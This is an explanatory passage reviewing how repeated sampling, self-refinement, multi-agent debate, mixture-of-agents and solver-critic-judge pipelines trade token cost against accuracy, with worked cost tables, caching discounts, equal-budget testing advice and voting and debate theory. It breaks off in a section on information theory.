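# Token cost and accuracy in language-model reasoning: repeated sampling, debate, assigned roles and judges

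## Ways to spend more tokens on one question

A large language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, usually at one price for tokens the model reads (input) and another for tokens it generates (output). The same question can cost very different amounts, because a model can reply in a few tokens, or it can reason at length, answer many times and take a vote, criticise its own draft, or exchange messages with other copies of itself. The extra tokens often raise accuracy. Researchers disagree about which method is most accurate for a given number of tokens, and whether the elaborate methods help only because they use more tokens.

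A word problem from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) can show how the methods differ. A treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. How many gems are in the chest? There are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, so the answer is 595. The debate below follows a transcript from the paper. The runs of the other methods are invented for illustration.

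### One model working alone

The simplest method is a single call. The model reads the instructions and the question, then writes a chain-of-thought, which is one line of reasoning that ends in an answer (for example, "175 − 35 = 140 rubies, 2 × 140 = 280 emeralds, 175 + 140 + 280 = 595 gems"). Most papers compare their methods against this baseline. A single call can also use more tokens by reasoning for longer before it answers. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives one call the whole budget of thinking tokens, which are the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning, excluding the prompt and the final answer.

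Self-consistency sends the same prompt several times and returns the most common final answer. It draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the reasoning paths differ. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step, would mostly repeat the same path. The model generates each path from the question alone, and a program then extracts and counts the final answers. If five paths end in 595, 560, 595, 225 and 595, the method returns 595. The counting uses no tokens, but it requires answers that a program can match, so the method suits numbers and multiple choice better than essays. It also cannot return an answer that none of the paths reached.

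In self-refinement, the model criticizes and revises its own work. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) alternates two kinds of call after the first draft. In a feedback call, the model reads the question and the draft and writes a criticism. For example, if the draft takes 35 off the emeralds as well as the rubies and arrives at 560, the criticism might be that there are twice as many emeralds as rubies, so there are 280 emeralds, not 245. In a refining call, the model reads the question with all earlier drafts and criticisms and writes a new draft. The loop ends when the model's feedback suggests no more changes or when it reaches a limit, which was four iterations in these experiments. The last draft is the answer.

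Refinement can fix a mistake only if the feedback call detects it, and in mathematics the feedback missed most mistakes. ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good in 94% of cases, and GPT-3.5 solved 64.1% of the problems both before and after refinement. The method did far better on open-ended writing, where a draft can improve in many ways. Evaluators preferred GPT-4's refined dialogue responses 74.6% of the time and its first attempts 25.4% of the time.

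### Calls that read one another

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) sorts methods by which call reads which output. A method counts as more samples if it combines independent samples by a fixed rule. It counts as more thinking if a single thread reads only its own earlier output, so self-refinement belongs here even though it makes several calls. It counts as more agents if any call reads another thread's output. An agent is a model instance with its own prompt and its own share of the conversation.

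Multi-agent debate is the best-known method of that last kind. In the treasure-chest transcript, two copies of ChatGPT first answer separately. Agent 1 sets up the algebra wrongly and answers 225, while agent 2 answers 595. A vote at this point would be a tie. In the second round, each agent receives the other's solution and a prompt to update its response. Agent 1 corrects its number of rubies but miscounts the emeralds and answers 560, while agent 2 stays at 595. After another exchange, both answer 595. A debate with K agents and T rounds makes K × T calls, and the input to every call after the first round includes the other agents' solutions as well as the question.

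Du and colleagues found that the agents nearly always converged on one answer. When they do not, the procedure needs a rule for choosing one. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found three such rules in common use: taking a majority vote, using a judge, or continuing the discussion until nobody objects.

Mixture-of-agents, described in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), arranges the calls in layers. The first layer consists of several "proposers", each of which reads only the question and writes a full answer. For the treasure chest, three proposers might write 595, 560 and 225. Each call in the next layer reads the question and all three answers, with an instruction to combine them into one better response and a warning that some may be wrong. After the last layer, a single call,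 the aggregator, reads that layer's answers and writes the final one. Three proposers, a second layer of three calls and the aggregator make seven calls.

Because the aggregator writes a new text, the method also works on tasks where a program can't count votes. In the paper's tests on open-ended instructions, having the aggregator write a new answer worked better than having the same model pick one of the proposals.

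### Solver, critic and judge

Role-differentiated reasoning gives calls different jobs, unlike the methods so far, in which calls at the same stage do the same job. In a minimal pipeline, a solver reads the question and writes 560 with its working. A critic reads the question and the working, and writes only an objection: the rubies are already 35 fewer, so nothing more should come off the emeralds. A judge, a call that selects or rules on answers from other calls, reads all of this and gives 595. If the judge may only accept or reject, it rejects 560 and sends the problem back to the solver, adding another round of calls.

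Role-based designs vary considerably. One system that Tran and Kiela tested sends the full question to two solvers, a fact extractor that lists the relevant entities and constraints, and a skeptic that looks for pitfalls. Each receives a quarter of the thinking budget, and an aggregator combines their outputs. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes AgentVerse as first using a model call to decide which experts the question needs, then having one solver work with three critics. A role is usually just a few lines of prompt. The critic's prompt, reproduced in the same paper, tells the model to question the others' judgement and keep its remarks short.

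### Copies, roles and different models

Several "agents" may be copies of one model with the same prompt, copies of one model with different roles, or different models, and the difference matters when interpreting the evidence.

Copies of a model with the same prompt differ only because sampling is random, as in self-consistency and the opening round of the treasure-chest debate. Assigning roles changes the instructions but not the model, so a critic has no knowledge that the solver lacks. Different models have had different training and may fail on different questions, but one of them may be weaker than the rest. Tillmann's review lists prompted roles and model families as separate kinds of agent profile, and a study that changes both at once cannot show which one helped.

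The mixture-of-agents paper compares proposals from a single model with proposals from several. It measures how often an automatic evaluator prefers the system's response to one from GPT-4, corrected for length. With the same aggregator throughout, one proposal gave 47.8%, six proposals sampled from one Qwen model gave 56.7%, and six proposals from six different models gave 61.3%. The score was highest, at 63.8%, when another single model, WizardLM, supplied all the proposals. This suggests that the choice of model can matter more than variety, and *VeriMoA* (2025) cites a later analysis in which results tracked the quality of the proposers more closely than their diversity.

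### What the first papers compared

Self-consistency is the oldest of the multi-call methods covered here. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) compared 40 sampled paths with one greedy chain. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. Later papers use self-consistency as a low-token baseline, but this gain came from generating 40 times as many chains as the method it was compared with. In side experiments, the team compared voting with other ways of using the same number of outputs. They advised starting with 5 or 10 paths, since most of the gain came early.

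Du and colleagues introduced debate among copies of a model the following year. They compared it with a single agent, with an agent that reflects on its own answer, and, on the reasoning tasks, with a majority vote. Using three agents and two rounds, they measured these accuracies:

| Method | Arithmetic (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 67.0 ± 4.7 | 77.0 ± 4.2 |
| Single agent with reflection | 72.1 ± 4.5 | 75.0 ± 4.3 |
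| Majority vote | 69.0 ± 4.6 | 81.0 ± 3.9 |
| Debate | 81.8 ± 2.3 | 85.0 ± 3.5 |

Debate called the agents again after their first answers and had them read one another's work, so it used more tokens than the vote, as Du and colleagues acknowledged. On GSM8K, voting alone produced half of debate's eight-point gain over a single agent, and a larger vote might have produced some of the rest. The gap on arithmetic would be harder to close with a larger vote, because voting added only two points there. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared debate with a vote that generated a similar number of tokens. On GSM8K, three small models debating for three rounds beat a single agent but did no better than a vote over nine independent samples.

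Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, added a judge to multi-agent debate. They argued that once a model working alone is confident in an answer, reflection produces nothing new, even if the answer is wrong. They named this failure "Degeneration-of-Thought". In their method, an affirmative debater argues against a negative one whose prompt tells it to disagree. After each round, a judge decides whether a correct solution has emerged. If none has after three rounds, the judge extracts an answer from the whole exchange.

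On 200 arithmetic questions with tempting wrong answers, GPT-3.5 alone scored 26.0%, self-reflection 27.5%, self-consistency 29.5% and the judged debate 37.0%. The debate's lead over self-consistency is 15 questions, but it is hard to interpret because the paper gives a sampling temperature of 0 for its experiments. Repeated samples hardly differ at that setting, so if it also applied to self-consistency, taking a vote among them could hardly improve accuracy. Liang and colleagues listed the extra running time as a limitation of their method.

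Madaan and colleagues tested whether refinement did better only because it produced more text. Human raters preferred the refined output to all four plain samples, but the comparison was by number of outputs, not tokens. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) found that, with the same number of tokens, self-refinement did worse than repeated sampling in models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *Reasoning in Token Economies* and wrote that researchers tested their strategies on different datasets and rarely considered whether the baselines had used as much compute. They named two exceptions, one that plotted results against the number of queries and one that plotted them against the number of tokens.

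### Two rival claims

The first claim is that repeated samples are largely redundant and that roles use the tokens better. Sampled paths share a model and a prompt, so they tend to repeat the same reasoning or the same mistake. The twentieth path uses as many tokens as the second but rarely changes the vote. Loo (2025) argues in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* that when a strong model already solves most problems in one pass, further paths are nearly identical. On this view, a critic or a fact extractor does work that no sampled path has done, and can lead the group to an answer that none of its members gave at the start. Du and colleagues observed debates in which every agent started with a wrong answer and ended with the right one. Tillmann cites a software development experiment in which removing the role descriptions from the prompts hurt performance more than any other change.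 *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) reports that a panel of specialist roles performed best on clinical prediction while using fewer tokens than most competing multi-agent methods.

Tran and Kiela, and before them Wang, Jain and colleagues, argue instead that the gains credited to roles and debate come from using more tokens, and that most of the advantage disappears when the simple method gets the same budget. Each role adds a model call, while the usual baseline makes only one. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) points out that debaters also use part of their budget to read what their peers wrote, whereas self-consistency leaves the whole budget for reasoning. Tran and Kiela accept that several agents may help when one model makes poor use of a long or noisy context.

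These claims are not exact opposites, because repeated samples could be redundant and assigned roles no better. In that case, one good chain-of-thought would be the sensible choice. Loo similarly advises saving repeated sampling for hard questions and does not recommend roles.

The most direct evidence on the dispute comes from equal-budget comparisons, which give every method the same budget under a stated measure of cost. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi splits a system's gain over a single call into what the best method without communication would gain from the same budget, and the remainder. Only the remainder can be credited to coordination. The budgets don't always have to be equal. A role pipeline deserves credit if it beats a baseline with at least as large a budget, but not if a baseline with the same or a smaller budget does at least as well.

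Other measurements test the explanations behind the claims. If samples are redundant, they should be wrong on the same questions, and voting should stop improving accuracy after a few samples. If assigned roles improve accuracy, it should fall when the same calls run on the same budget without the role descriptions. If the content of agents' messages matters, accuracy should also fall when an experimenter replaces the messages with text about unrelated questions, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi did. If the benefit comes from pooling information, it should be largest when each agent has evidence the others lack and small when all of them have read the same prompt.

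## How token cost is counted

Two methods can have equal budgets by one measure and very different budgets by another. For example, a debate and a vote may each make nine calls, while the debate has three times as much input text. The choice of what to count can therefore change which method looks better when they are compared at equal budgets.

### What each measure includes

The simplest measure of token cost is the number of calls to the model. Wang and colleagues compare several measures in *Reasoning in Token Economies* and note that researchers can calculate this one before running anything. It is only a rough guide, because a call that reads a long transcript counts the same as a call that reads one sentence. Counting calls therefore favors methods with long calls, such as debate or a single call that reasons at length.

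Counting only generated tokens leaves out everything the model reads, which favors debate, mixture-of-agents and other methods that feed one call's output into another. Counting total tokens, input plus output, favors methods with short inputs and long outputs, such as self-consistency. Wang and colleagues preferred total tokens, partly because many providers at the time charged the same price for input and output tokens.

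Tran and Kiela count thinking tokens, which measure how much reasoning a method does. Their budget limits the reasoning inside each call, but not the message the call passes on or the input of the call that reads it. This favors debates and role pipelines, because the budget does not count the messages they exchange. Tran and Kiela still found that a single call did at least as well at most budgets, so the choice of measure does not explain their result.

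*Think More or Read More?* uses the strictest accounting for debate, because it counts both the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes against one fixed window. Suppose that each call has 1,000 tokens, the question takes 200 and every reply takes 300. A debater who reads the question and two peer replies has 200 tokens left, too few to write its own reply, while an independent sample has 800. This constraint applies to a small model on a server with a short context limit. It matters much less for short questions on the current Claude models, which accept a million tokens according to Anthropic's *Pricing* page.

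For someone paying a provider, the natural measure is money:

cost = input price × input tokens + output price × output tokens

Running time matters more to someone waiting for an answer. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) estimates running time from the time a chip needs to do the arithmetic and the time it needs to move the model's weights from memory to its compute cores. Most studies of compute count only the arithmetic.

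Methods take less time when their calls can run in parallel. Nine samples can all start at once, but the second round of a debate can't start until the first ends. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, debates with three agents and three rounds took 1.6 times as long as votes over nine samples, although they generated only 1.06 times as many tokens.

Methods can also rank differently by time than by tokens. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) measured both on economics questions with the model Qwen3-8B. Self-consistency with nine paths used about 14,700 tokens and 5.65 seconds per question. The paper's variant of debate used about 8,200 tokens but took 6.28 seconds, partly because it searches a memory of past experience, which takes time but generates no tokens.

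### A worked example

For a 200-token question and 300-token replies, self-consistency with nine samples uses 1,800 input tokens, because the question is counted once per sample, and 2,700 output tokens. These totals leave out the short instructions that go with the question and replies.

A debate of three agents over three rounds also takes nine calls and produces 2,700 output tokens. The three opening calls have 200 input tokens each. The six later calls have 800 each, because their input consists of the question and two peer replies. The debate therefore uses 5,400 input tokens.

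In a role pipeline, the solver reads 200 tokens, the critic reads 500 (the question and the solution) and the judge reads 800 (the question, the solution and the criticism). Together they read 1,500 tokens and write 900.

The last column of the table uses the price of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model for technical work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

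| Method | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens generated | Total tokens | Cost (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 1 | 200 | 300 | 500 | 1.4 |
| Solver, critic and judge | 3 | 1,500 | 900 | 2,400 | 4.8 |
| Self-consistency, nine samples | 9 | 1,800 | 2,700 | 4,500 | 12.2 |
| Debate, three agents and three rounds | 9 | 5,400 | 2,700 | 8,100 | 15.1 |

The debate and self-consistency generate the same number of tokens, but the debate uses 1.8 times as many when input is included. It costs about 1.24 times as much money, because the extra tokens are all input, and output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens for every Claude model on Anthropic's price list.

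The size of the vote that the debate should be compared with therefore depends on the measure. The matching vote has 9 samples by generated tokens, about 11 by money and about 16 by total tokens. For the role pipeline, it has 3 samples by generated tokens, between 3 and 4 by money and nearly 5 by total tokens. By any of these measures, a single call is too weak a baseline for the pipeline, and a vote of nine samples is too strong.

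Agents in a debate often read more than this example assumes. If every agent reads the whole transcript so far, including its own replies, the agents read 9,900 tokens between them, and the debate's total is 2.8 times that of self-consistency. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* measured a ratio of 3.4 for debates with the same number of agents and rounds, and attributes the difference to agents rereading transcripts.

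### Shared prompts and caching

The example counts the same question nine times for self-consistency. Some interfaces return several samples from one request, and Wang and colleagues count the prompt only once in that case. The vote's input then falls from 1,800 tokens to 200. The debate's input falls only from 5,400 to 5,000, because its agents can share a prompt only in the opening round. After that, each agent reads a different pair of replies. With these counts, the debate uses 2.7 times as many total tokens as the vote and costs 1.35 times as much.

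Prompt caching is a more general discount. The provider saves the model's internal state after processing the start of a prompt, and later requests that start with the same text can reuse it. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* page, saving text for five minutes with Fable 5.2 costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price, and reusing it costs 0.025 times that price. OpenAI also charges 1.25 times the ordinary price to save text on its recent models. Reuse costs 0.1 times the ordinary price on most of them and 0.05 times on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI calculates that, at the 0.1 rate, processing a shared prefix in ten requests costs 2.15 times the ordinary price of processing it once, compared with 10 times without caching.

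Several conditions limit the saving:

- The shared text must be long enough. The minimum is 512 tokens on Fable 5.2 and 1,024 on OpenAI's recent models, so the 200-token question does not qualify.
- The text must match from the beginning. If each call opens with a different role description, the calls cannot share the question that follows it. Moving the role description to the end solves this.
- On Anthropic's service, a saved prompt becomes available only once the first response has started. Nine samples sent at the same moment all pay the full input price, so caching them means accepting a short delay.

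With caching, a debate whose agents read more text can be cheaper than one whose agents read less. Suppose all three agents read the whole transcript in the same order, with any individual instructions at the end. Without caching, this debate costs 1.53 times as much as the nine-sample vote on Fable 5.2. With caching, and with one call in each round starting before the others, it costs about 1.10 times as much, compared with 1.24 times for the debate whose agents read only two peer replies.

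A longer input can also make the vote cheaper. Padding the question to 512 tokens would raise the vote's total input from 1,800 tokens to 4,608 but cut the input charge by more than half.

Other discounts don't change the ratios. Anthropic takes 50% off both input and output for requests that can wait for batch processing, although each round of a debate would have to be a separate batch. Fable 5.2 also has a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price. Because prices and discounts change, a cost in dollars is hard to reuse unless the paper also reports the number of input and output tokens.

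### Hidden and unused thinking tokens

A researcher who runs an open model can count every token it generates, but with a commercial model may have to rely on the provider's count. Tran and Kiela had this problem with Google's Gemini 2.5 models. Users can request a thinking budget, but Google's documentation describes it as a guide, and a model can use more or fewer tokens.

For each run, Tran and Kiela recorded how many thinking tokens Google's interface reported. They also counted the words in the reasoning text it returned and converted them at ten tokens to seven words. They tested single calls to Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions that require linking four facts. With a requested budget of 10,000 tokens, the interface reported an average of 1,687 thinking tokens, but the visible reasoning was only 251 words long, or about 359 tokens. With a budget of 1,000, the reported count was 637, and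 the visible text was almost as long.

Tran and Kiela describe the reported token counts as inflated and suggest that they may include reasoning the interface never shows. If so, the counts could be accurate and the visible text incomplete, but an outside researcher cannot tell whether this is the case.

The reported count was also sometimes lower than the visible one. With a requested budget of 100 tokens on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a pipeline that plans the question and then solves it step by step reported 84 thinking tokens but produced about 670 tokens of visible text. The two counts can also give different answers about which system did more thinking. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with a budget of 1,000 tokens, the interface reported 816 tokens for the single call and 644 for the pipeline, while the visible text came to about 390 and 693 tokens, respectively.

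Tran and Kiela therefore matched the requested budgets, the only quantity they could set directly. This was reasonable, but their Gemini systems may have used different numbers of thinking tokens under the same budget.

The same problem arises with open models, where the counts are reliable, because a model can stop well before it reaches its limit. These are the average numbers of thinking tokens that Qwen3-30B used on FRAMES, a set of questions that require combining several facts:

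| System | Budget of 1,000 | Budget of 2,000 | Budget of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 800 | 1,103 | 1,307 |
| Step-by-step pipeline | 889 | 1,321 | 1,808 |
| Debate | 1,000 | 1,944 | 4,061 |
| Four parallel roles | 999 | 1,934 | 4,850 |

At a budget of 1,000 tokens, the systems used fairly similar numbers of thinking tokens. At 10,000, the four roles used 3.7 times as many as the single call. This extra thinking could explain a win for the roles at that budget, but not why the single call kept up with the multi-agent systems.

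Very small budgets cause a different problem, because splitting them can leave each worker too few tokens to finish a solution. When Tran and Kiela gave the four-role system 100 thinking tokens, each role received 25. They report that no system produced useful reasoning at this budget, and it was the only one at which the single call was not best or level with the best. *Think More or Read More?* found that accuracy stays near zero until a model has room for a full solution and then rises steeply. If a solution takes 300 tokens, a budget of 900 lets three workers finish, but nine workers with 100 tokens each will all fail. The test with nine workers would show that the budget was split too thinly, but little about whether their roles were useful.

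Debate transcripts can also exceed the server's context limit without any warning from the software, as some did in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*. Debate initially appeared 1.8 points less accurate than sampling. After the team corrected the problem, the two were equally accurate.

Reported token use can be too low when a procedure relies on information that a real user would not have. Simhadri (2026), in *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, tested Reflexion, in which an agent criticizes a failed attempt and tries again. The experiment stopped the retries as soon as the answer key showed that an attempt was correct. Simhadri warns that the reported token use is therefore a lower bound, and that accuracy would be lower without the answer key.

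### What an equal-budget test should report

For a fair test, researchers have to state how they measure cost and what that measure leaves out. They should report the input, output and thinking tokens actually used, each separately, along with any token limit they requested. Readers can then recalculate the cost at their own prices. The count should cover every call, including calls for planning, judging and combining answers.

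Some papers divide total tokens by the number of correct answers. Simhadri reports this figure alongside accuracy. It reflects how many tokens a method uses on failures, but it is a poor way to choose the best method. On all three of Simhadri's benchmarks, a plain agent that made one attempt used the fewest tokens per correct answer but also had the lowest accuracy.

The baseline needs to be set up as carefully as the method under test. A single call that stops early doesn't show what the model can do with its full budget. Tran and Kiela tried a version of the prompt that told the model to consider several interpretations before answering. At a budget of 10,000 tokens, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's reported thinking from 1,687 tokens to 3,000. For self-consistency, the sampling temperature also matters. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* ran its votes both at a single temperature and at the debating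 agents' range of temperatures, to separate the effect of debate from that of temperature.

All methods should answer the same questions, and the margin of error should be calculated for the difference between their scores. Suppose one method gets 80 out of 100 questions right and another gets 84. If they answered separate sets of questions, the 95% interval around the four-point difference would be about 11 points either way. If they answered the same set and disagreed on only ten questions, it would be about 6 points either way, because the questions on which they agree cancel out. Four points would still be inconclusive, but this paired comparison can detect smaller differences. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* uses paired intervals.

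Tran and Kiela instead give each system its own interval and treat a system as tied with the best one if their intervals overlap, which can hide a real difference. Some of their intervals also look wrong. One pipeline has an accuracy of 22.6%, which is outside its interval of 22.9% to 23.5%. That interval also looks too narrow, since the sampling error on the test's 1,175 questions would be about 2.4 points either way.

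The test should cover a range of budgets, because a single budget may be too small for one method to finish or so large that another leaves part of it unused. Wang and colleagues plotted accuracy against both queries and tokens, and Tran and Kiela tested six budgets from 100 to 10,000 thinking tokens. It is best to run the methods at each budget. Simhadri instead built budget curves afterwards from the logs, counting the questions that used the fewest tokens first, but a user does not know in advance which questions those will be.

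## What theory predicts about extra votes and extra messages

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each call to a model is right 60% of the time, independently of the other calls. A majority vote over five calls is right if at least three of them are. The chance of exactly three right answers is 34.6%, of four 25.9% and of five 7.8%, so the vote is right 68.3% of the time. With nine calls, it is right 73.3% of the time. If each call is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 31.7% of the time with five calls and 26.7% with nine. In both cases, voting returns the model's more common answer more often than a single call does. The French mathematician Condorcet published this result in 1785.

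When there are more than two possible answers, voting can favor the right answer even if most calls are wrong, as long as the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one. Say a call is right 40% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over three wrong answers, at 20% each. Five votes are then right 50.9% of the time, if ties are broken at random. If all the errors fall on the same wrong answer, five votes are right only 31.7% of the time.

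Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove a general version. If the right answer is the most likely one, with a margin Δ over the runner-up, a vote among N calls on a question with K possible answers fails with probability at most

exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²), provided that N > K/Δ².

The chance of failure therefore shrinks toward zero as N grows. But in the four-answer example, the bound applies only above 100 votes, so it is not much of a guide to the five or ten votes that people use.

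These probabilities apply to single questions, but a test score is an average over many. If a model is right 80% of the time on half the questions in a two-answer test and 40% on the other half, its average is 60%. Five votes raise that only to 63.0%, not the 68.3% expected if it were right 60% of the time on every question. More votes then lower the score, to about 59% with 21 votes and toward 50% as the vote becomes almost certain to be right on the easy half and wrong on the hard half. With unlimited samples, a vote's accuracy is the share of questions on which the right answer is the model's most likely answer.

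### Shared errors and the effective number of votes

Error correlation, written ρ, measures how strongly two calls tend to be right or wrong on the same questions. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. For any single question, the samples in self-consistency are independent, because the model generates each one without reading the others. Their errors are still correlated across a set of questions, because when one sample gets a question wrong, another often does too.

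Correlation limits how much averaging can smooth out. If a single vote has variance σ², the average of n independent votes has variance σ²/n. If every pair of votes has correlation ρ, the variance is σ²(1 + ρ(n − 1))/n. That equals the variance of a smaller number of independent votes:

effective number of votes = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1))

At ρ = 0.3, five samples are worth 2.3 independent votes and twenty are worth 3.0, so the last fifteen are largely redundant and add only 0.7 of a vote. No number of samples is worth more than 1/ρ, or 3.3 votes.

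Correlation between samples greatly reduces the accuracy gained from voting. For the two-answer question with 60% accuracy per call, a normal approximation to the vote count at ρ = 0.3 gives about 62% accuracy with five samples and 64% with twenty, with a ceiling just under 65% however many samples are drawn. Twenty independent votes would give more than 80%.

However, the effective number of votes measures how much new variation the samples contain, not whether they are converging on the right answer. In the test that is half easy and half hard, ρ is 0.17, so the formula gives up to six effective votes, and the same approximation predicts that accuracy will climb toward 69%. True accuracy peaks at 63% and then falls to 50%.

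### What it costs to read other agents

In a debate, extra agents bring extra messages as well as extra votes. Nguyen, Gupta and Le model the cost of those messages in *Think More or Read More?*, whose strict accounting counts reading and writing against the same window. Let each call have a window of W tokens. With n agents, a call has to read the question (q tokens), some fixed instructions (c tokens) and n − 1 messages of about m tokens each. The room left for reasoning is

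g = W − q − c − (n − 1)m

The next step is to find how accurate one agent is when it has only g tokens to write in. This doesn't require a debate. The researchers capped a single agent's output at various lengths and measured its accuracy at each. They fitted the results with an S-shaped curve:

β = p × g^κ / (g^κ + g₀^κ)

where β is the agent's accuracy, p is its ceiling, g₀ is the room at which it reaches half that ceiling, and κ sets the steepness.

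A vote's accuracy depends on the correct answer's margin over the most common wrong answer. This margin is δ = β − w(1 − β), where w is the share of errors that fall on that wrong answer. Multiplying δ by the square root of the effective number of votes gives an index for ranking group sizes. Groups with a higher index should vote more accurately.

The following table gives an example for a window of 2,000 tokens, using the constants for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K. The question takes 128 tokens, the instructions take 64 and each message takes 320. The accuracy ceiling is 87.4%, g₀ is 256 tokens, κ is 6.9, ρ is 0.36 and w is about 0.4.

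| Agents | Room to reason (tokens) | Accuracy of each agent (%) | Margin | Effective votes | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,808 | 87.4 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1,488 | 87.4 | 0.82 | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1,168 | 87.4 | 0.82 | 1.74 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 848 | 87.4 | 0.82 | 1.92 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 528 | 86.8 | 0.82 | 2.05 | 1.17 |
| 6 | 208 | 16.8 | −0.16 | 2.14 | −0.24 |

With up to five agents, reading the messages barely lowers accuracy, because a typical solution still fits in the remaining context window. With six agents, each call has only 208 tokens left for its solution, too few for most solutions, and accuracy drops sharply. With seven, the messages and question alone would overflow the window.

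The same reasoning proves that a peak exists. Each extra agent raises the effective number of votes by a smaller proportion than the last, and with correlated errors that proportion shrinks roughly as 1/n². Each extra agent also takes up m more tokens in every call, and the proportional loss of margin grows without limit as the margin approaches zero. If any group does better than a single agent, the best size must therefore come before the margin runs out. The best group is smaller when errors are more correlated and bigger when the window is larger, but it grows by no more than one agent for every m tokens added to the window.

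The window applies to each call, so a group of five uses roughly five times as many tokens as one agent. The theory's best group size is therefore the one with the highest accuracy, not the highest accuracy per token. The peak disappears when W is large or when reading doesn't reduce the room for reasoning. The index then keeps rising with group size, and only correlation limits it. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed w overstates how much errors agree when room is short, because few calls finish an answer. The negative margin for six agents is therefore too pessimistic, though the fall in individual accuracy does not depend on w.

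The theory also predicts that, before any revision, a vote without messages does at least as well as a debate of the same size. This follows almost directly from the model's assumptions, which include the room that messages take up but no benefit from their content. Suppose instead that reading peers' messages raises an agent's accuracy ceiling by Δp. Debate can then do better than the vote only if Δp, multiplied by the fraction of its ceiling the agent can reach in the remaining room, exceeds the accuracy the agent lost by having less room.

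In the example with five agents, the messages need to raise the ceiling by only 0.6 percentage points. With six, they would need to raise it by 366 points, which is impossible. When the window has plenty of room, the case for debate therefore depends on whether messages help at all, and the evidence is mixed. When each agent read one peer's answer and had ample room, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by 2.0 points on GSM8K and 3.8 on a harder multi-subject test, while Falcon3-7B's rose by 2.3 and 4.1 points on the same tests. Self-consistency matched or beat debate in 93% of the 980 settings the researchers compared.

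### Does discussion move agents toward the right answer?

Choi and colleagues give a different argument against communication, one that does not depend on how many tokens the messages use. They represent each agent by a set of weights, one for each possible answer. An agent's "belief" in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight, and the agent gives the answer with that probability. After each round, every agent increases each answer's weight by the number of agents, including itself, that gave that answer.

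Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, so that each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of their five answers are right, so a round adds 3 to the weight on the right answer and 2 to the weight on the wrong one. The weights become 6 and 4, which leaves belief in the right answer at 60%. If all five happen to be right, belief rises to 80%, and if none are, it falls to 30%, but the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 60%. The theorem is that belief in the right answer is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Discussion can move a particular debate toward or away from the right answer, but on average it does neither.

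The theorem concerns one agent's expected belief, not the accuracy of the final vote. In the example, the vote is right 68.3% of the time before any discussion and 66.7% of the time after one round. Each agent is still right 60% of the time on average, but all five have read the same answers, so they now tend to be right or wrong together. If the agents start at 40%, the same round of discussion raises the vote's accuracy from 31.7% to 33.3%. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, therefore overstate the result when they call it a proof that debate cannot surpass majority voting in expectation. The differences are small, though, and discussion is a poor use of tokens in this model.

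How much this matters for real debates depends on two premises. The first is that the agents are equal, meaning that each agent's belief matches the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition. It may fail if the agents are based on different models, or if they are arranged in a line, because those at the ends read fewer answers than those in the middle. But Choi and colleagues show that if unequal agents all read one another and their weights have the same total, their pooled belief is still a martingale, so inequality alone doesn't produce a gain.

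The other premise, that every answer counts equally, is harder to accept. In the model, a careful derivation and a lucky guess each add 1. Advocates of debate expect it to work because an agent can read a peer's solution, find the mistake and correct it. The model leaves this out because it only counts answers. Zhu and colleagues, who build on the same framework, list as a limitation that it ignores agents' own reasoning.

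When agents do influence each other, the result can also be worse than counting their votes. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) cites an experiment with logic puzzles in which majority pressure suppressed independent correction, and another study that found language models conforming to majorities. An agent that gives way to the majority regardless of the reasoning would abandon correct minority answers.

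Measurements fit the theorem only roughly. When Choi and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B agents debate for five rounds, the agents' average accuracy changed by about a point or less on four of seven tests but fell by between 4 and 9 points on the other three.

### Can messages contain more than their source?

Tran and Kiela argue from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context available to a single agent, and M the messages that agents in a multi-agent system pass on. The agents produce M from C, so M cannot contain information about Y that was not already in C. This is the data processing inequality, I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For example, if a message about the treasure chest from the opening section gives the number of rubies but omits the number of diamonds, its reader cannot work out the total.

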